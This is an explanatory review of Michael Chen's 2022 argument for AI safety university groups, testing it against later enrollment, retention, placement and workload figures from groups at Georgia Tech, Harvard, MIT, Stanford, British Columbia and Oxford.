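# Michael Chen's 2022 case for AI safety university groups, and how the groups performed

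## What Chen argued in 2022, and on what evidence

An AI safety university group is a student group that gets students interested in AI safety and helps them gain the skills to work on it. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. These groups worry mainly about existential risk from AI, the possibility that such systems wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Many of the first groups grew out of the student clubs of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and pursue the most effective ways of doing good.

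Running such a group is a form of field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to grow a research or policy field. Some funders call it capacity-building. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving lists university groups among the projects the grantmaker has funded and calls capacity-building extremely impactful.

Michael Chen made an early case for the groups in *AI safety university groups: a promising opportunity to reduce existential risk*. He published it under the username mic on 30 June 2022 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism (EA) movement's discussion site, and a copy appeared the next day on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI. Chen had started the EA club at Georgia Tech in August 2021 and graduated in May 2022. He wanted readers to start AI safety groups, or at least to advertise an online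 course to students, and he asked anyone interested to fill out a form so that an organisation called AI Safety Hub could help them. In August 2025 he added a line directing readers to Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety field-building. Work on starting groups has continued, and in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, a team that helps students found them asks for the names of candidates at strong universities that have no group.

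### The argument

Chen began with the risk that AI systems, which developers train to maximise some objective, often do so in ways nobody wanted. YouTube's recommendation algorithm, for example, had learned to hold people's attention and ended up showing them more and more extreme content, and the language model GPT-3 could produce offensive text or leak personal information. He expected the stakes to rise as systems became more capable, and he warned that methods good enough for a simple model might fail on an advanced one. He wrote that companies such as Google Brain and Meta AI were building more general systems while investing little in making them safe.

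So the field needed more talented people, Chen argued, in jobs ranging from machine learning research and policy to security, operations and communications. The pool was certainly small. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of about 300 people working directly on AI safety. The count is so strict that the profile's author would not have included the time spent writing it.

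Chen saw universities as the place to find recruits because they have many able people who are still choosing a career. But he wrote that the vast majority of students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. He cited no survey for this, though the claim was plausible in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out.

The remaining steps describe what a group does. An introductory course reaches students who have not met the subject, and some of them decide they want to work on it. The group then helps those students gain the skills to do so. Chen suggested deep learning courses, research with a professor, applications to summer programmes, and joint projects such as replicating a well-known machine learning paper. He admitted that students who know what to do don't always do it, and thought they might need some extra support.

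A group's effect on the field is roughly the number of students who take the course, times the share of them who end up in safety work, times the share of those who would not have got there anyway. High enrollment therefore adds little if either share is close to zero. Chen had good figures for enrollment, one figure relevant to the share who end up in safety work, and almost no evidence on how many of those would have got there anyway.

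### The course, and the cheaper option

Chen recommended AGI Safety Fundamentals, a semester-long reading and discussion programme on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do.) Richard Ngo, who by 2022 worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote the first version of the curriculum in January 2021. Each week, participants spend two and a half hours on readings and exercises, then meet for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator who already knows the readings. The course starts with an introduction to machine learning and the case for existential risk. Later weeks cover ways to teach a system human preferences, ways to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to check, and careers in the field. Students need no background in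 computer science, though Chen thought it helped.

An organiser has to write an application form, publicise the course and lead the discussions, for which a facilitator guide exists. Chen called this fairly straightforward, but it takes many hours. A class of 33, split into groups of four to six, makes six to eight groups, which need nine to twelve hours of led discussion every week, before any preparation or administration. Two weeks earlier, in a post about starting EA clubs, Chen had estimated that running the equivalent EA course took a whole team 5 to 15 hours a week in total. In the same post, he said his own club had nine organisers after its first semester, doing about two full-time jobs' worth of work, and later 17 organisers and facilitators, which is much more help than one interested student has at the start.

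For people without the time, he suggested advertising the virtual version that the EA group in Cambridge ran and leaving the rest to its facilitators. He guessed this might take a couple of hours. An organiser could email all the computer science students through a mailing list, post on Reddit or Discord, or ask professors to forward a message. Chen advised leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream. Georgia Tech's advertising had stressed current research in deep learning and offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk, to everyone who filled out a one-minute form.

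The virtual course may not have suited the students Chen most wanted to reach. In March, he had doubted whether Cambridge's application process would work for people completely new to EA or AI safety.

### Three groups in spring 2022

Chen's evidence that all this worked came from three universities.

At Georgia Tech, 33 people took AGI Safety Fundamentals between February and April 2022. Chen reported that about 15 of them now planned to work in AI safety, and that about 30 had no previous contact with the EA club.

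The EA club at Imperial College London held a weekly reading group on AI safety papers with 10 to 20 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing or AI. It gave away more than 100 books and ran a seminar series with speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. In February, 11 members went on a research retreat to prepare entries for a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it has learned. Francis Rhys Ward, a doctoral student who helped direct the group, also gave a lecture on long-term AI risk in Imperial's AI ethics module.

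The OxAI Safety Hub at Oxford organised a series of talks, the first of which drew about 70 people. When Chen wrote, the group was still running AGI Safety Fundamentals for about 60 participants. Over the summer it was organising research projects mentored by local AI safety researchers. Oxford was an unusual place to try this because it already had the largest EA student group in the world, as Chen had noted in March.

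The figures from Imperial and Oxford are counts of people who came or signed up. They are decent evidence that students will turn up, and the retreat suggests that some will then do a fair amount of work. Neither case includes a number for career plans, so the claim that these courses make people more likely to work on safety rests on the evidence from Georgia Tech.

### Fifteen of thirty-three

Fifteen of 33 is 45%, a high share for a reading course. The figure counts intentions stated shortly after the course ended, and Chen did not explain how he counted them. There is no record of how many of the 33 already had such plans in January, and no comparison group, such as similar students who applied somewhere without a course. The course may therefore have changed anywhere from none to all of the 15 plans, depending on how many of the 15 had already considered safety work.

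There is also no follow-up on those students. The university's later group, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, reports placing more than 15 members in safety roles in 2025–26, but those are different students.

The missing baseline matters more because Chen had written in an earlier comment that most applicants to the Georgia Tech course were quite interested in existential risk from AI. The club had turned away only one of them. Chen wrote the comment for a competition held by the FTX Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The competition offered $5,000 prizes for new project ideas and had a deadline of 7 March. He proposed that the fund pay students to build AI safety groups at leading computer science universities, alongside their studies or during a semester off, and used the course, then under way, as an example.

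He also thought, though he made no formal count, that applicants were fairly or completely new to both AI safety and EA. They were still quite interested, probably because the application had them read a Vox article on AI as a threat to humanity and the introduction to *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Some of this interest therefore existed before the first meeting. If the readings did much of the persuading, the group deserves the credit, but eight or more weeks of discussion may have added little. The application may instead have drawn people who were already inclined to agree.

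The comment lists 36 participants (22 students on campus, 11 online master's students, a teaching assistant and two alumni), but the June post lists 33. Chen did not explain the difference. A few early dropouts could explain it, in which case nearly everyone still stayed.

Chen knew that this sort of number is weak evidence. In his mid-June post on EA clubs, he estimated that about 7 of the 50 people who took his club's general EA course planned to apply its ideas seriously in their careers, but he warned readers in a note not to take this as the number of careers the club had really changed. The AI safety post has no such note beside the figure of 15, though the same caution applies.

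The other Georgia Tech figure, that about 30 participants had no earlier contact with the EA club, is better supported. In March Chen had counted only four applicants with any prior engagement, and he thought most applicants had come through plain emails in the computing college's newsletter. He concluded that the model could work at other large computer science universities with no EA presence. But the club was only a semester old when the course began, so few students had had much chance to encounter it. Some participants had already come across AI safety through EA, LessWrong or Robert Miles's YouTube videos. An experienced EA team also ran the course, so the Georgia Tech results don't show how it would have gone without one.

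### Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the count of groups

Chen lists Harvard, MIT and Stanford among nine groups that he knew had run AGI Safety Fundamentals that semester, but his post does not use them as case studies. The other six were Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. Stanford's organisers confirm in *The Tree of Life*, an account of their strategy, that they ran the course locally in the spring.

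Chen also mentioned plans and needs at three universities. Harvard's EA club wanted another full-time organiser for AI safety, Stanford was planning shared work sessions where students would hold one another to their goals, and people elsewhere could help MIT's group. He set no numerical targets for any of the three, so their later results can be used only to test his general claims.

Chen argued that the area was neglected because he knew of 16 groups running significant AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA university groups worldwide. (His footnote names 17.) Only a handful offered anything on AI governance. He later added that the number had nearly doubled to about 30 by November 2022, within five months of the post. It has grown a good deal since.

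### The risks he saw

Chen thought a badly run group could do harm. Organisers can easily make AI safety sound absurd, and a student who gets that impression may not come back to the subject. Worse, students excited by the economic promise of AGI could go off to build it. He therefore advised organisers to start small, ask someone for feedback before emailing a whole university, and stay in touch with other organisers. His advice on publicity is somewhat at odds with this caution, because advertising that offers deep learning and leaves out the danger will attract some students who mainly want to do deep learning, and the course then has to change their minds.

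Chen also advised some readers against running a group. He argued that people who would be much better at safety work than the students they might recruit should probably do that work instead, and that nobody should give up key chances to gain technical experience to run a group. These exceptions are large because the students best able to teach the course often have the most promising research careers ahead of them.

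Chen added in a footnote that research impact is heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for most of it. By his figure, the most influential machine learning researchers have about 1,000 times as many highly influential citations as others. He took this as a reason to look for students likely to become exceptional. It is also a reason to be careful with headcounts, including his own, because a course with five participants can do more for the field than one with 60 if one of the five turns out to be exceptional.

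Hardly anyone argued with him in public. The EA Forum version has one comment and the LessWrong version none.

### Five claims to test

Chen's case comes down to five claims that later evidence can support or undermine.

1. Groups are fairly easy to start and run. Heavy workloads, or groups that fold when their founders graduate, would count against this.
2. An introductory course attracts dozens of students. Sign-ups are the easy part to count, and the better test is how many are still attending at the end.
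3. The groups raise the number of people who work on AI safety. That takes records of what members went on to do, and some estimate of what they would have done otherwise.
4. They reach people whom EA clubs miss. Here it matters how members first heard of AI safety, and whether they would soon have heard of it elsewhere.
5. The area is neglected, so that one more group or organiser makes a real difference. This was truer of 16 groups than of 30, and it becomes harder to maintain as funders and full-time staff move in.

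## Recruiting and keeping students at Harvard, MIT and Stanford

In the semester before the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) opened, students handed out copies of *The Precipice*, ran reading groups on existential risk and held weekly dinners, so by spring 2022 some people on campus already cared about the subject. Alexander Davies, an undergraduate, and a few others emailed them individually to invite them to join HAIST, and nearly all did. Davies told The Harvard Crimson a year later that he started the group after his machine learning research led him to arguments that powerful AI systems might be dangerous.

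After three months, HAIST had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering careers in AI safety. But the club admitted people roughly on the basis of whether they were considering such a career, so the high proportion mostly reflects who was admitted.

Members met for two hours on Monday evenings. They ate dinner, read a paper in silence for about half the time, and then discussed it. There was no homework. Davies messaged most members beforehand, especially the ones he thought might not come, and made sure the food was good. A club like this is about as easy to run as Chen suggested, if the university already has a dozen interested students and a few who know the literature well enough to choose the readings.

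### From 15 students to 130

That autumn, the organisers turned a single reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students into two large clubs, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), in three months. They published their results at the start of December in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. They put most of their effort into an introductory fellowship, which is an unpaid beginner course. Sam Marks organised it and adapted the material from AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course Chen had recommended.

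More than 230 people applied to the course, and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote, or about 46% of those who enrolled and a quarter of those who applied. The course was nearly over by then, so the share who finished was probably about the same or slightly lower.

Chen's claim that a course can attract dozens of students holds up here, even counting only the people who stayed. They included undergraduates as well as graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science. But the count combines two universities with an unusual number of strong technical students, and a course elsewhere would have fewer of them to recruit.

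The two AI governance groups kept a far higher share of their participants, with 14 of 15 still attending. A commenter from Stanford guessed that most of the 15 were already interested in governance and that a larger course would lose more. The commenter also noted that the main course had about ten people in each group, compared with four to six in Chen's format, and wondered whether the larger groups had driven some people away.

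### Why people stayed and why they left

The organisers advertised through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends directly. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also very important. Chen had similarly suggested leaving "existential risk" out of the publicity.

The organisers also moved all the reading from home into weekly two-hour meetings and extended the course from seven weeks to ten. They thought participants understood the readings better this way and had better discussions. The change also cut the weekly time commitment roughly in half, which may have kept some busy students from leaving.

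Organisers watched how the groups that met early in the week reacted to the readings, and replaced weak readings before later groups got to them. They sometimes gave different groups different readings to see which worked better, but published no figures on the results. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. HAIST had its own office near campus, where people worked, ate and stayed after meetings.

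MIT's programmes lost significantly more people than Harvard's, though the organisers didn't publish separate figures. They suggested that MIT's group, MAIA, lost more because it had no office, started later in the semester and had fewer groups of friends joining together, and perhaps because MIT students disliked reading groups. Because these differences occurred together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Knowing would help organisers decide whether to pay for an office or just start earlier, which costs almost nothing.

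The course also introduced popular material too late. Many participants' favourite part was recent work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. The organisers planned to move it earlier, which seems sensible, though only people who stayed could have named it as their favourite, and those who left may have wanted something else.

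The course also took the organisers' time away from students who had already decided to work on safety. The organisers had planned to spend more of the autumn on machine learning skills and research, but they received more good applications than they expected. Advanced meetings at MIT started late, and full members had little to do beyond a weekly reading meeting and the retreats at the end of the semester.

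A research programme paired 20 students with mentors, but it didn't open until late October, and most of the students did little research that term. One organiser guessed that almost none of them had done research before, and said the main value was in learning how. Many of the people the programme attracted were excited about AI but didn't care much about safety, as Chen had feared. The organiser's remedy was to begin with several weeks on safety, so that people who weren't interested would leave before the technical teaching.

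Two retreats drew 85 people in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations. Several participants at each retreat said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organisers did not say how many, and people often feel more motivated just after an enjoyable retreat.

### How much work it took

More than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week, and several worked on the groups nearly full time. Together they worked more than 130 hours a week, the equivalent of over three full-time jobs. Chen had estimated that a whole team would need 5 to 15 hours a week to run the equivalent EA course. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the Harvard and MIT organisers also opened an office and ran two retreats, and their course was several times larger. Even so, the results at Harvard and MIT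 are weak evidence of what a couple of students can achieve in their spare time.

Other groups may find it even harder to match the facilitators than the hours. Most universities don't have a dozen alignment researchers nearby who will lead a discussion every week. HAIST had signed up most of its facilitators over the summer. The organisers knew smaller groups would lack this capacity and recommended getting one or two main programmes right before adding more.

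A student who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California asked in the comments what to do without experienced researchers. One of the organisers advised against a research programme, because badly mentored projects can put students off the subject, and suggested teaching machine learning skills instead.

Chen's description therefore fits a small reading group much better than a large course. His lower-effort option, advertising someone else's course, avoids most of this work.

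### Stanford's plan

Stanford's organisers wrote a plan before they expanded. Gabriel Mukobi published it in summer 2022 as *The Tree of Life*, and he credited Chen and Davies with the parts that worked. Stanford's EA club had been holding more and more events on AI. Emails about an AI speaker brought in students the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the club's introductory EA course and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some people in the club felt it no longer had room for other causes. The organisers split off a new group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), partly to reach students who would never join an EA club.

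Mukobi models his four stages on a tree. The soil is the whole pool of students, whom the group reaches through mass emails and short talks in classes, then invites to an introductory session with free food and books. The roots are a reading group where students find out whether the work suits them, and he expected many to leave during this stage. The trunk is the core membership, made up of those who finish the reading group and still seem promising. Organisers meet these members one to one and hold weekly sessions where they work side by side and report on their goals. The branches are the professionals and former members who offer advice and jobs.

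This outreach was broader than Harvard's, which had first targeted students in advanced technical classes. Mukobi responded to the objection that the field needs a few exceptional people more than many good ones by arguing that broad outreach also finds more exceptional people. He also thought that jobs in governance, security and operations depended less on rare talent.

His main measure of success was how many students the group moved into useful AI safety careers that they would not have entered otherwise. He meant to weigh that number against the students' ability, the sense of community and the group's reputation on campus. This is a much better measure than attendance, but the plan has no method for estimating what the students would have done without the group.

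Mukobi also roughly estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students (four hours), hold five half-hour meetings with core members (two and a half hours) and organise an event (three and a half hours). One organiser could therefore support 16 course members and 5 core members, and four could support 64 and 20. The estimate leaves out publicity and scheduling before term, which he says is most of the critical work. It also comes to about half an hour per student each week, whereas the Harvard and MIT organisers spent at least an hour for each person who enrolled.

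Even with these figures, Mukobi probably wouldn't have recommended the plan to a newer community without an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. This is much more cautious than Chen's "fairly straightforward", although the two wrote within months of each other and Chen had commented on Mukobi's draft.

One reader asked whether organisers would do better to build their own skills, since most of them presumably wanted careers in safety too. Mukobi replied that organisers also learn by leading discussions and running research projects, and that the most advanced students need not do the organising. At Harvard and MIT, however, the most advanced people available led the discussions, and the organisers thought this was a large part of why the course worked.

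### Stanford's first year

In a note added to the plan in June 2023, Mukobi called SAIA's first academic year "quite successful" but wrote that the group had diverged significantly from some of the plans, without saying which.

According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussion courses by July 2023. Mukobi had emailed the whole university about a student-led seminar, warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" and offered free bubble tea at a half-hour introduction. The seminar counted for course credit, which probably helped keep students coming. There is no figure for how many started, so nobody can compare Stanford's retention with Harvard's.

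Later that year Mukobi applied for a grant towards his own graduate school costs. In *Empowering AI Governance*, he described SAIA as a community of over 100 active core members with three classes and a supervised research programme. The original plan was for four organisers to support 20 core members. Either the group had grown far faster than he expected or he was now using "core member" more loosely. The looser use is fairly likely, because about 100 people had finished the courses.

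The newspaper also reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered undergraduate leaders a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, said the movement drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. Much of what students read and discussed in the courses came from online forums, and Paul Edwards, who co-taught a Stanford class on human extinction, thought it escaped the checking that academic experts would give it.

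Edwards also said that Stanford's computer science department would soon offer a regular class on alignment, taught by a postdoctoral fellow. Some of the students SAIA was recruiting could then have found the subject without the group.

### The groups since 2023

Student clubs often collapse when their founders graduate, but the Harvard and MIT groups have survived for four years. HAIST, which by 2024 was calling itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), has had new directors since Davies. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* listed seven board members and nine other organisers in 2026. In March 2026 the two groups held a joint workshop for students and professionals from around the country. In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student, described leaving the workshop with more sympathy for people who work at AI companies and a stronger sense that AI might soon automate research.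 The student still intended to go to graduate school.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local organisation, supports both groups and runs machine learning bootcamps for their members. Open Philanthropy gave $612,470 through the initiative for MAIA's operating costs and office. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists another grant of $1,170,000 for the operating costs of both groups. We can't infer much from their survival about how a club without such funding would do.

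Membership of Harvard's group grew from about 15 in 2022 to 35, including some MIT students, in March 2023. It had reached about 95 by spring 2025, according to AI Safety Student Team's *AISST Membership Application*, which also describes a high bar for membership. The team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* reports that the course gets over a hundred applicants each semester and has places for about half. Some of that page dates from 2023, so these figures may be out of date.

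MIT AI Alignment reports larger numbers, with more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people on Slack, a group messaging service, but it doesn't define "active". Members need not be MIT students, but in *Get Involved* the group asks applicants to have taken the introductory course or have equivalent experience. The course now lasts eight weeks. It still has sections of about ten people and no homework, though each section has two facilitators during term. Harvard's version also runs for two hours a week with a meal, so both groups have kept the format their organisers liked in 2022.

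Neither group seems to have published a retention figure since then, and the 46% from autumn 2022 remains the best number available for any of the three universities.

The research output is less impressive than it first appears. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), from the AI Safety Student Team, reports more than 24 papers and policy works by members since the start of June. Undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of them. Cole Salvador was the sole author of a report on government licensing of large AI projects, and Rowan Wang worked on a method that stops a language model when it begins to produce something harmful. But the total also includes work by PhD students and postdocs, who had little need for a student club to teach them research, and three of the papers are about MRI scanning. The group acknowledges that many members "come to AISST equipped to contribute".

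MAIA reports 43 papers by members and alumni, who did the work across their own research groups and institutions, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Research*. A paper counts if at least one author is a current or former member. At least one paper, on why outside auditors need deeper access to AI systems, appears on both groups' lists, so adding the totals would count some work twice. The lists are good evidence that the groups attract capable researchers, but they can't show how much of the research would have happened anyway.

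There is less evidence about members' careers. MAIA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research among the places where members and alumni have worked, and the AI Safety Student Team displays employers' logos, but neither gives numbers. Gabriel Wu, a former director of the Harvard group, now does alignment research at OpenAI, according to MATS, a research training programme. Mukobi went on to study how technical research can help governments regulate AI. But both men ran their groups, and people that committed are among the most likely to have entered the field without a group's help.

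Little is recorded about the Stanford group's later performance. Stanford AI Alignment's page on the EA Forum has a mission statement but no results. No study appears to have followed everyone who started a course at any of the three groups and compared them with similar students who didn't.

The most direct evidence that a group changed someone's path comes from individual accounts. Isha Agarwal, an MIT undergraduate in the ERA Fellowship's research programme, became interested in AI safety through MAIA and now studies ways of getting around language models' safeguards. None of the groups has published a count of students like her.

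## From introductory course to safety work at Georgia Tech and elsewhere

The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, Chen's old university, has published two yearly reviews that include numbers for several steps between a student's application and a job. Gaurav Sett founded the group in 2022, according to Georgia Tech's news pages, and by April 2026 more than 70 students were taking its course each semester.

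The reviews count different kinds of success, which are easy to confuse. An intention is what students say about their future careers. Engagement means they keep attending and taking part in the group's activities. A placement is a job, paid fellowship or research programme outside the group. Unlike a stated intention, a placement requires an outside organisation to pick the student over other applicants.

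Even a placement may not lead to a career in AI safety. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. About 11% did another fellowship afterwards. Clay also estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety, but he did not formally define such work and could see only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn.

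### Who stays

In 2024–25 the Georgia Tech group received more than 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, so roughly 100 to 130 people took the introductory course. Each cohort met for 90 minutes a week. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, while more than 90% of the organisers and engaged members had taken the course.

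Both figures can be true because nearly all engaged members come through the course, but most people who take it leave. Suppose 120 people take the course and 22 of them become engaged, while two others join by another route. Then 18% of participants stay, and 92% of engaged members have taken the course.

The organisers also ran a track on testing language models at the university's main AI hackathon. About half of those who submitted a project went on to take the course or become engaged members. This share isn't directly comparable with the 20% figure, because taking the course was enough to count and anyone who finishes a hackathon project has already shown some willingness to work.

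The following year brought more than twice as many applications. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative gives these figures for its four courses:

| Course, 2025–26 | Applied | Accepted | Accepted for online groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 30 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 17 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 18 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 10 |

In total, the group received 359 applications and accepted about 169 of them. It accepted a third of its applicants in the autumn and more than three quarters in the spring. The organisers later regretted turning away several of the autumn applicants. Twenty-seven of the people accepted were not students.

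Technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. If everyone accepted had come to the first meeting, about 100 of the 169 would have been there at the end. The technical figure is close to the 46% that Harvard and MIT kept in 2022, when their governance groups also lost hardly anyone. Georgia Tech's organisers now suggest starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 people to finish with five or six.

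They also plan to favour in-person groups because they find it easier to keep people engaged in them. Their numbers give this only limited support, since the policy courses kept far more people than the technical ones, even though most policy participants were online and most technical participants were not. The subject, or the kind of student it attracts, may matter more than whether a group meets in person. Policy programmes can lose people too. At George Washington University, 12 students signed up for a programme in which each would write a policy memo, and five finished.

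### More than 15 placements

Between the two reviews, more than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group took paid fellowships or full-time jobs, including at MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship programme and the Horizon Fellowship. This is good evidence that members of a group outside Harvard, MIT and Stanford can get competitive positions.

The 15 placements and the 169 newcomers are different groups of people, so dividing one by the other, which gives 9%, doesn't show what share of participants get placements. Parv, for example, belongs among the placements but not the newcomers. He was already an organiser when he helped write the 2024–25 review, and he has since completed the Astra fellowship and become chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. There are probably others like him. One organiser who wrote advice for other groups in early 2025 thought that the most impactful careers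 to come out of the groups had often been the organisers' own.

More than half of the 169 entered the course in spring 2026, and the review came out on 24 July, so few of them had had time to apply for a fellowship, let alone start one. Any placements they get will appear in later reviews.

The group's list of outside opportunities also mixes jobs with temporary fellowships, grants, the Georgia House of Representatives and "many" projects in SPAR, a research mentoring programme. The review doesn't say which of these it counts among the 15, or whether one person can count twice.

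The figure is also not comparable with Chen's 15 of 33 in 2022, which counted stated plans, and the match between the two numbers is a coincidence.

A group could get a usable rate by following everyone who started a course in a given year. BlueDot Impact did roughly this for an online alignment course it ran in 2022. By 2024, 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, were working about full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Chen's numbers lacked a starting figure like this. The 37% is a high share, but an online course draws on a much wider pool than one campus, so it is weak evidence about Georgia Tech. The Georgia Tech group could copy the method with little effort, since it already has the application forms.

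### After the course

Most people who finish the Georgia Tech course aren't yet good enough for programmes like MATS, and few professors there work on AI safety, so participants have no obvious next step. The organisers tried several ways to provide one, with poor results.

In spring 2025 they started self-study groups for ARENA, a programming-heavy curriculum for people who want to do alignment research. Eight people joined in the first weeks, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers after graduating. Of the roughly 40 people who eventually took part, two still work with the initiative. Some of the rest may be studying or working on safety elsewhere, but stated plans were evidently a poor guide to who would stay.

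The organisers blamed the format, in which they had offered mentorship only on request, and concluded that a demanding curriculum needs much more contact. A programme at the University of British Columbia gives this explanation some support. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe 15 students who worked through the same curriculum for four hours every Thursday evening, with dinner provided and a doctoral student there to help. Few dropped out over seven weeks, but the group got only halfway through the first chapter, so keeping students in a programme is not enough to teach them to do research.

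Georgia Tech's organisers also set up six research projects, supplying the ideas, forming the teams and mentoring them. They expect two to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Participants and the organisers managing them said they lacked time. It was also very easy to sign up and slack off later, so signing up was a weak sign of who would finish.

In a third attempt, the organisers asked students to choose mentors from SPAR's list of projects, propose follow-up ideas and spend a week or two on them. The organisers offered to help contact mentors, but no one carried on with a project afterwards.

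The organisers are not sure they should fix the gap after the course, because they may learn from it who can act without prompting, as anyone who contributes to AI safety will have to do at some point. That is a fair point about research, where much of the work is deciding what to do next, but it is less persuasive for a second-year student who has never worked on a research project and may not know how one starts.

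### One-to-one meetings and early interest

The group's experienced organisers now spend more of their time on a small number of people. Leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers, because they think students need more than blogs and speakers before they'll give up a conventional career. In these meetings, an organiser can find out what a student doubts and suggest something specific to apply for.

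The review gives three success stories. One is Parv himself, who became an organiser within about a week of a dinner with Yixiong. Another is Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science who met the two of them to talk about his research. They kept talking, and he later joined MATS and began setting up an organisation to study how training data shape language models' personas. Matlin also told the university that the group's course had helped him apply for such opportunities, though he was already a trained researcher and mainly needed a new direction for his work.

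The organisers say that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed interest in AI safety early on. This suggests that the course works partly by finding people who were already inclined towards the subject and giving them a reason to stay.

But the organisers also look for promising people early and give them introductions, workshops and encouragement. These students would do better than the rest even if early interest had no effect of its own. To separate the effect of early interest from that of the extra help, a group would have to record everyone's interest at the first meeting and track who received the help. At least one career seems to have begun with the group. A commenter on the review says it played a substantial role in introducing them to safety, which they now work on full-time.

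### Fifty participants at British Columbia

Lucy and Josh started their group in 2024 hoping to get one to three students really excited about AI safety. About 50 people joined its programmes in the first academic year, and each of its three social events drew 30 to 50 or more. The university had no visible AI safety community before, so the turnout supports Chen's view that plenty of students will come if somebody starts a group.

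Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. They guess that the group helped cause at least some of these careers, and judge its overall effect "significant but not huge." One attendee, whom Lucy met at a dance class, already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He later got into both MATS and the Anthropic Fellowship. If several of the others had similar backgrounds, the count of seven would be weaker evidence of the group's effect.

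The group also ran the kind of survey that Chen's evidence needed. Participants in the autumn technical course rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 people at the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

The small rise could come entirely from people leaving. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match them. But if the last 16 respondents were all among the first 22, and the six who left had averaged about 2.7, the mean would have risen to 3.69 without anyone changing their mind. Josh, who led one of the discussion groups, didn't get the impression that participants were changing their plans either.

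This surprised him, because he had expected that students who had thought little about their careers would often switch once they heard strong arguments about AI risk. He now thinks that many see safety jobs as scarce and hard to get, and have no local professors or alumni to show them otherwise. Some need a steady income or have families who expect one. Others may take months or years to absorb the arguments.

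The group's own message probably contributed. It had presented AI safety as covering bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, and most of the members it attracted wanted to talk about present-day harms. Chen's advice to keep existential risk out of the publicity may well attract many people, but British Columbia's organisers then spent much of the year in a dispute over what the group was for.

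### What other organisers think

Organisers from 13 groups later compared notes through meetings and written accounts, and about 15 of them voted on a list of claims at a workshop. They voted 9 to 0.5 in favour of explicitly mentioning catastrophic risks in advertising, but 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible if that meant sounding "doomy". They also voted 9 to 2 in favour of having participants do the readings during sessions. Georgia Tech is now considering this because so many of its participants skipped the readings.

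They favoured, by the same margin, accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. But Georgia Tech's organisers find selection so unreliable that they would rather run more courses as long as the applicants are promising. The votes include no data on what participants did later, and the organisers themselves describe their conclusions as rough early guesses. They reported mixed success at best with research projects run inside a group.

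A student who ran the Oxford group for a year came to think that its talks weren't worth the effort. The most engaged participants were happy to attend social events without talks. The organiser had tried to serve philosophers, economists and engineers at once, and felt the group did a mediocre job for each. The best work came from members who took charge of one thing they loved.

The Oxford group also had trouble finding a new organiser, which can easily happen when a group succeeds in turning its members into researchers. It had recruited technical students who wanted to do research and found it more interesting and prestigious than organising. The organiser took the job mainly because no one else seemed willing, then spent the year stressed and behind.

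### Career clubs and graduate students

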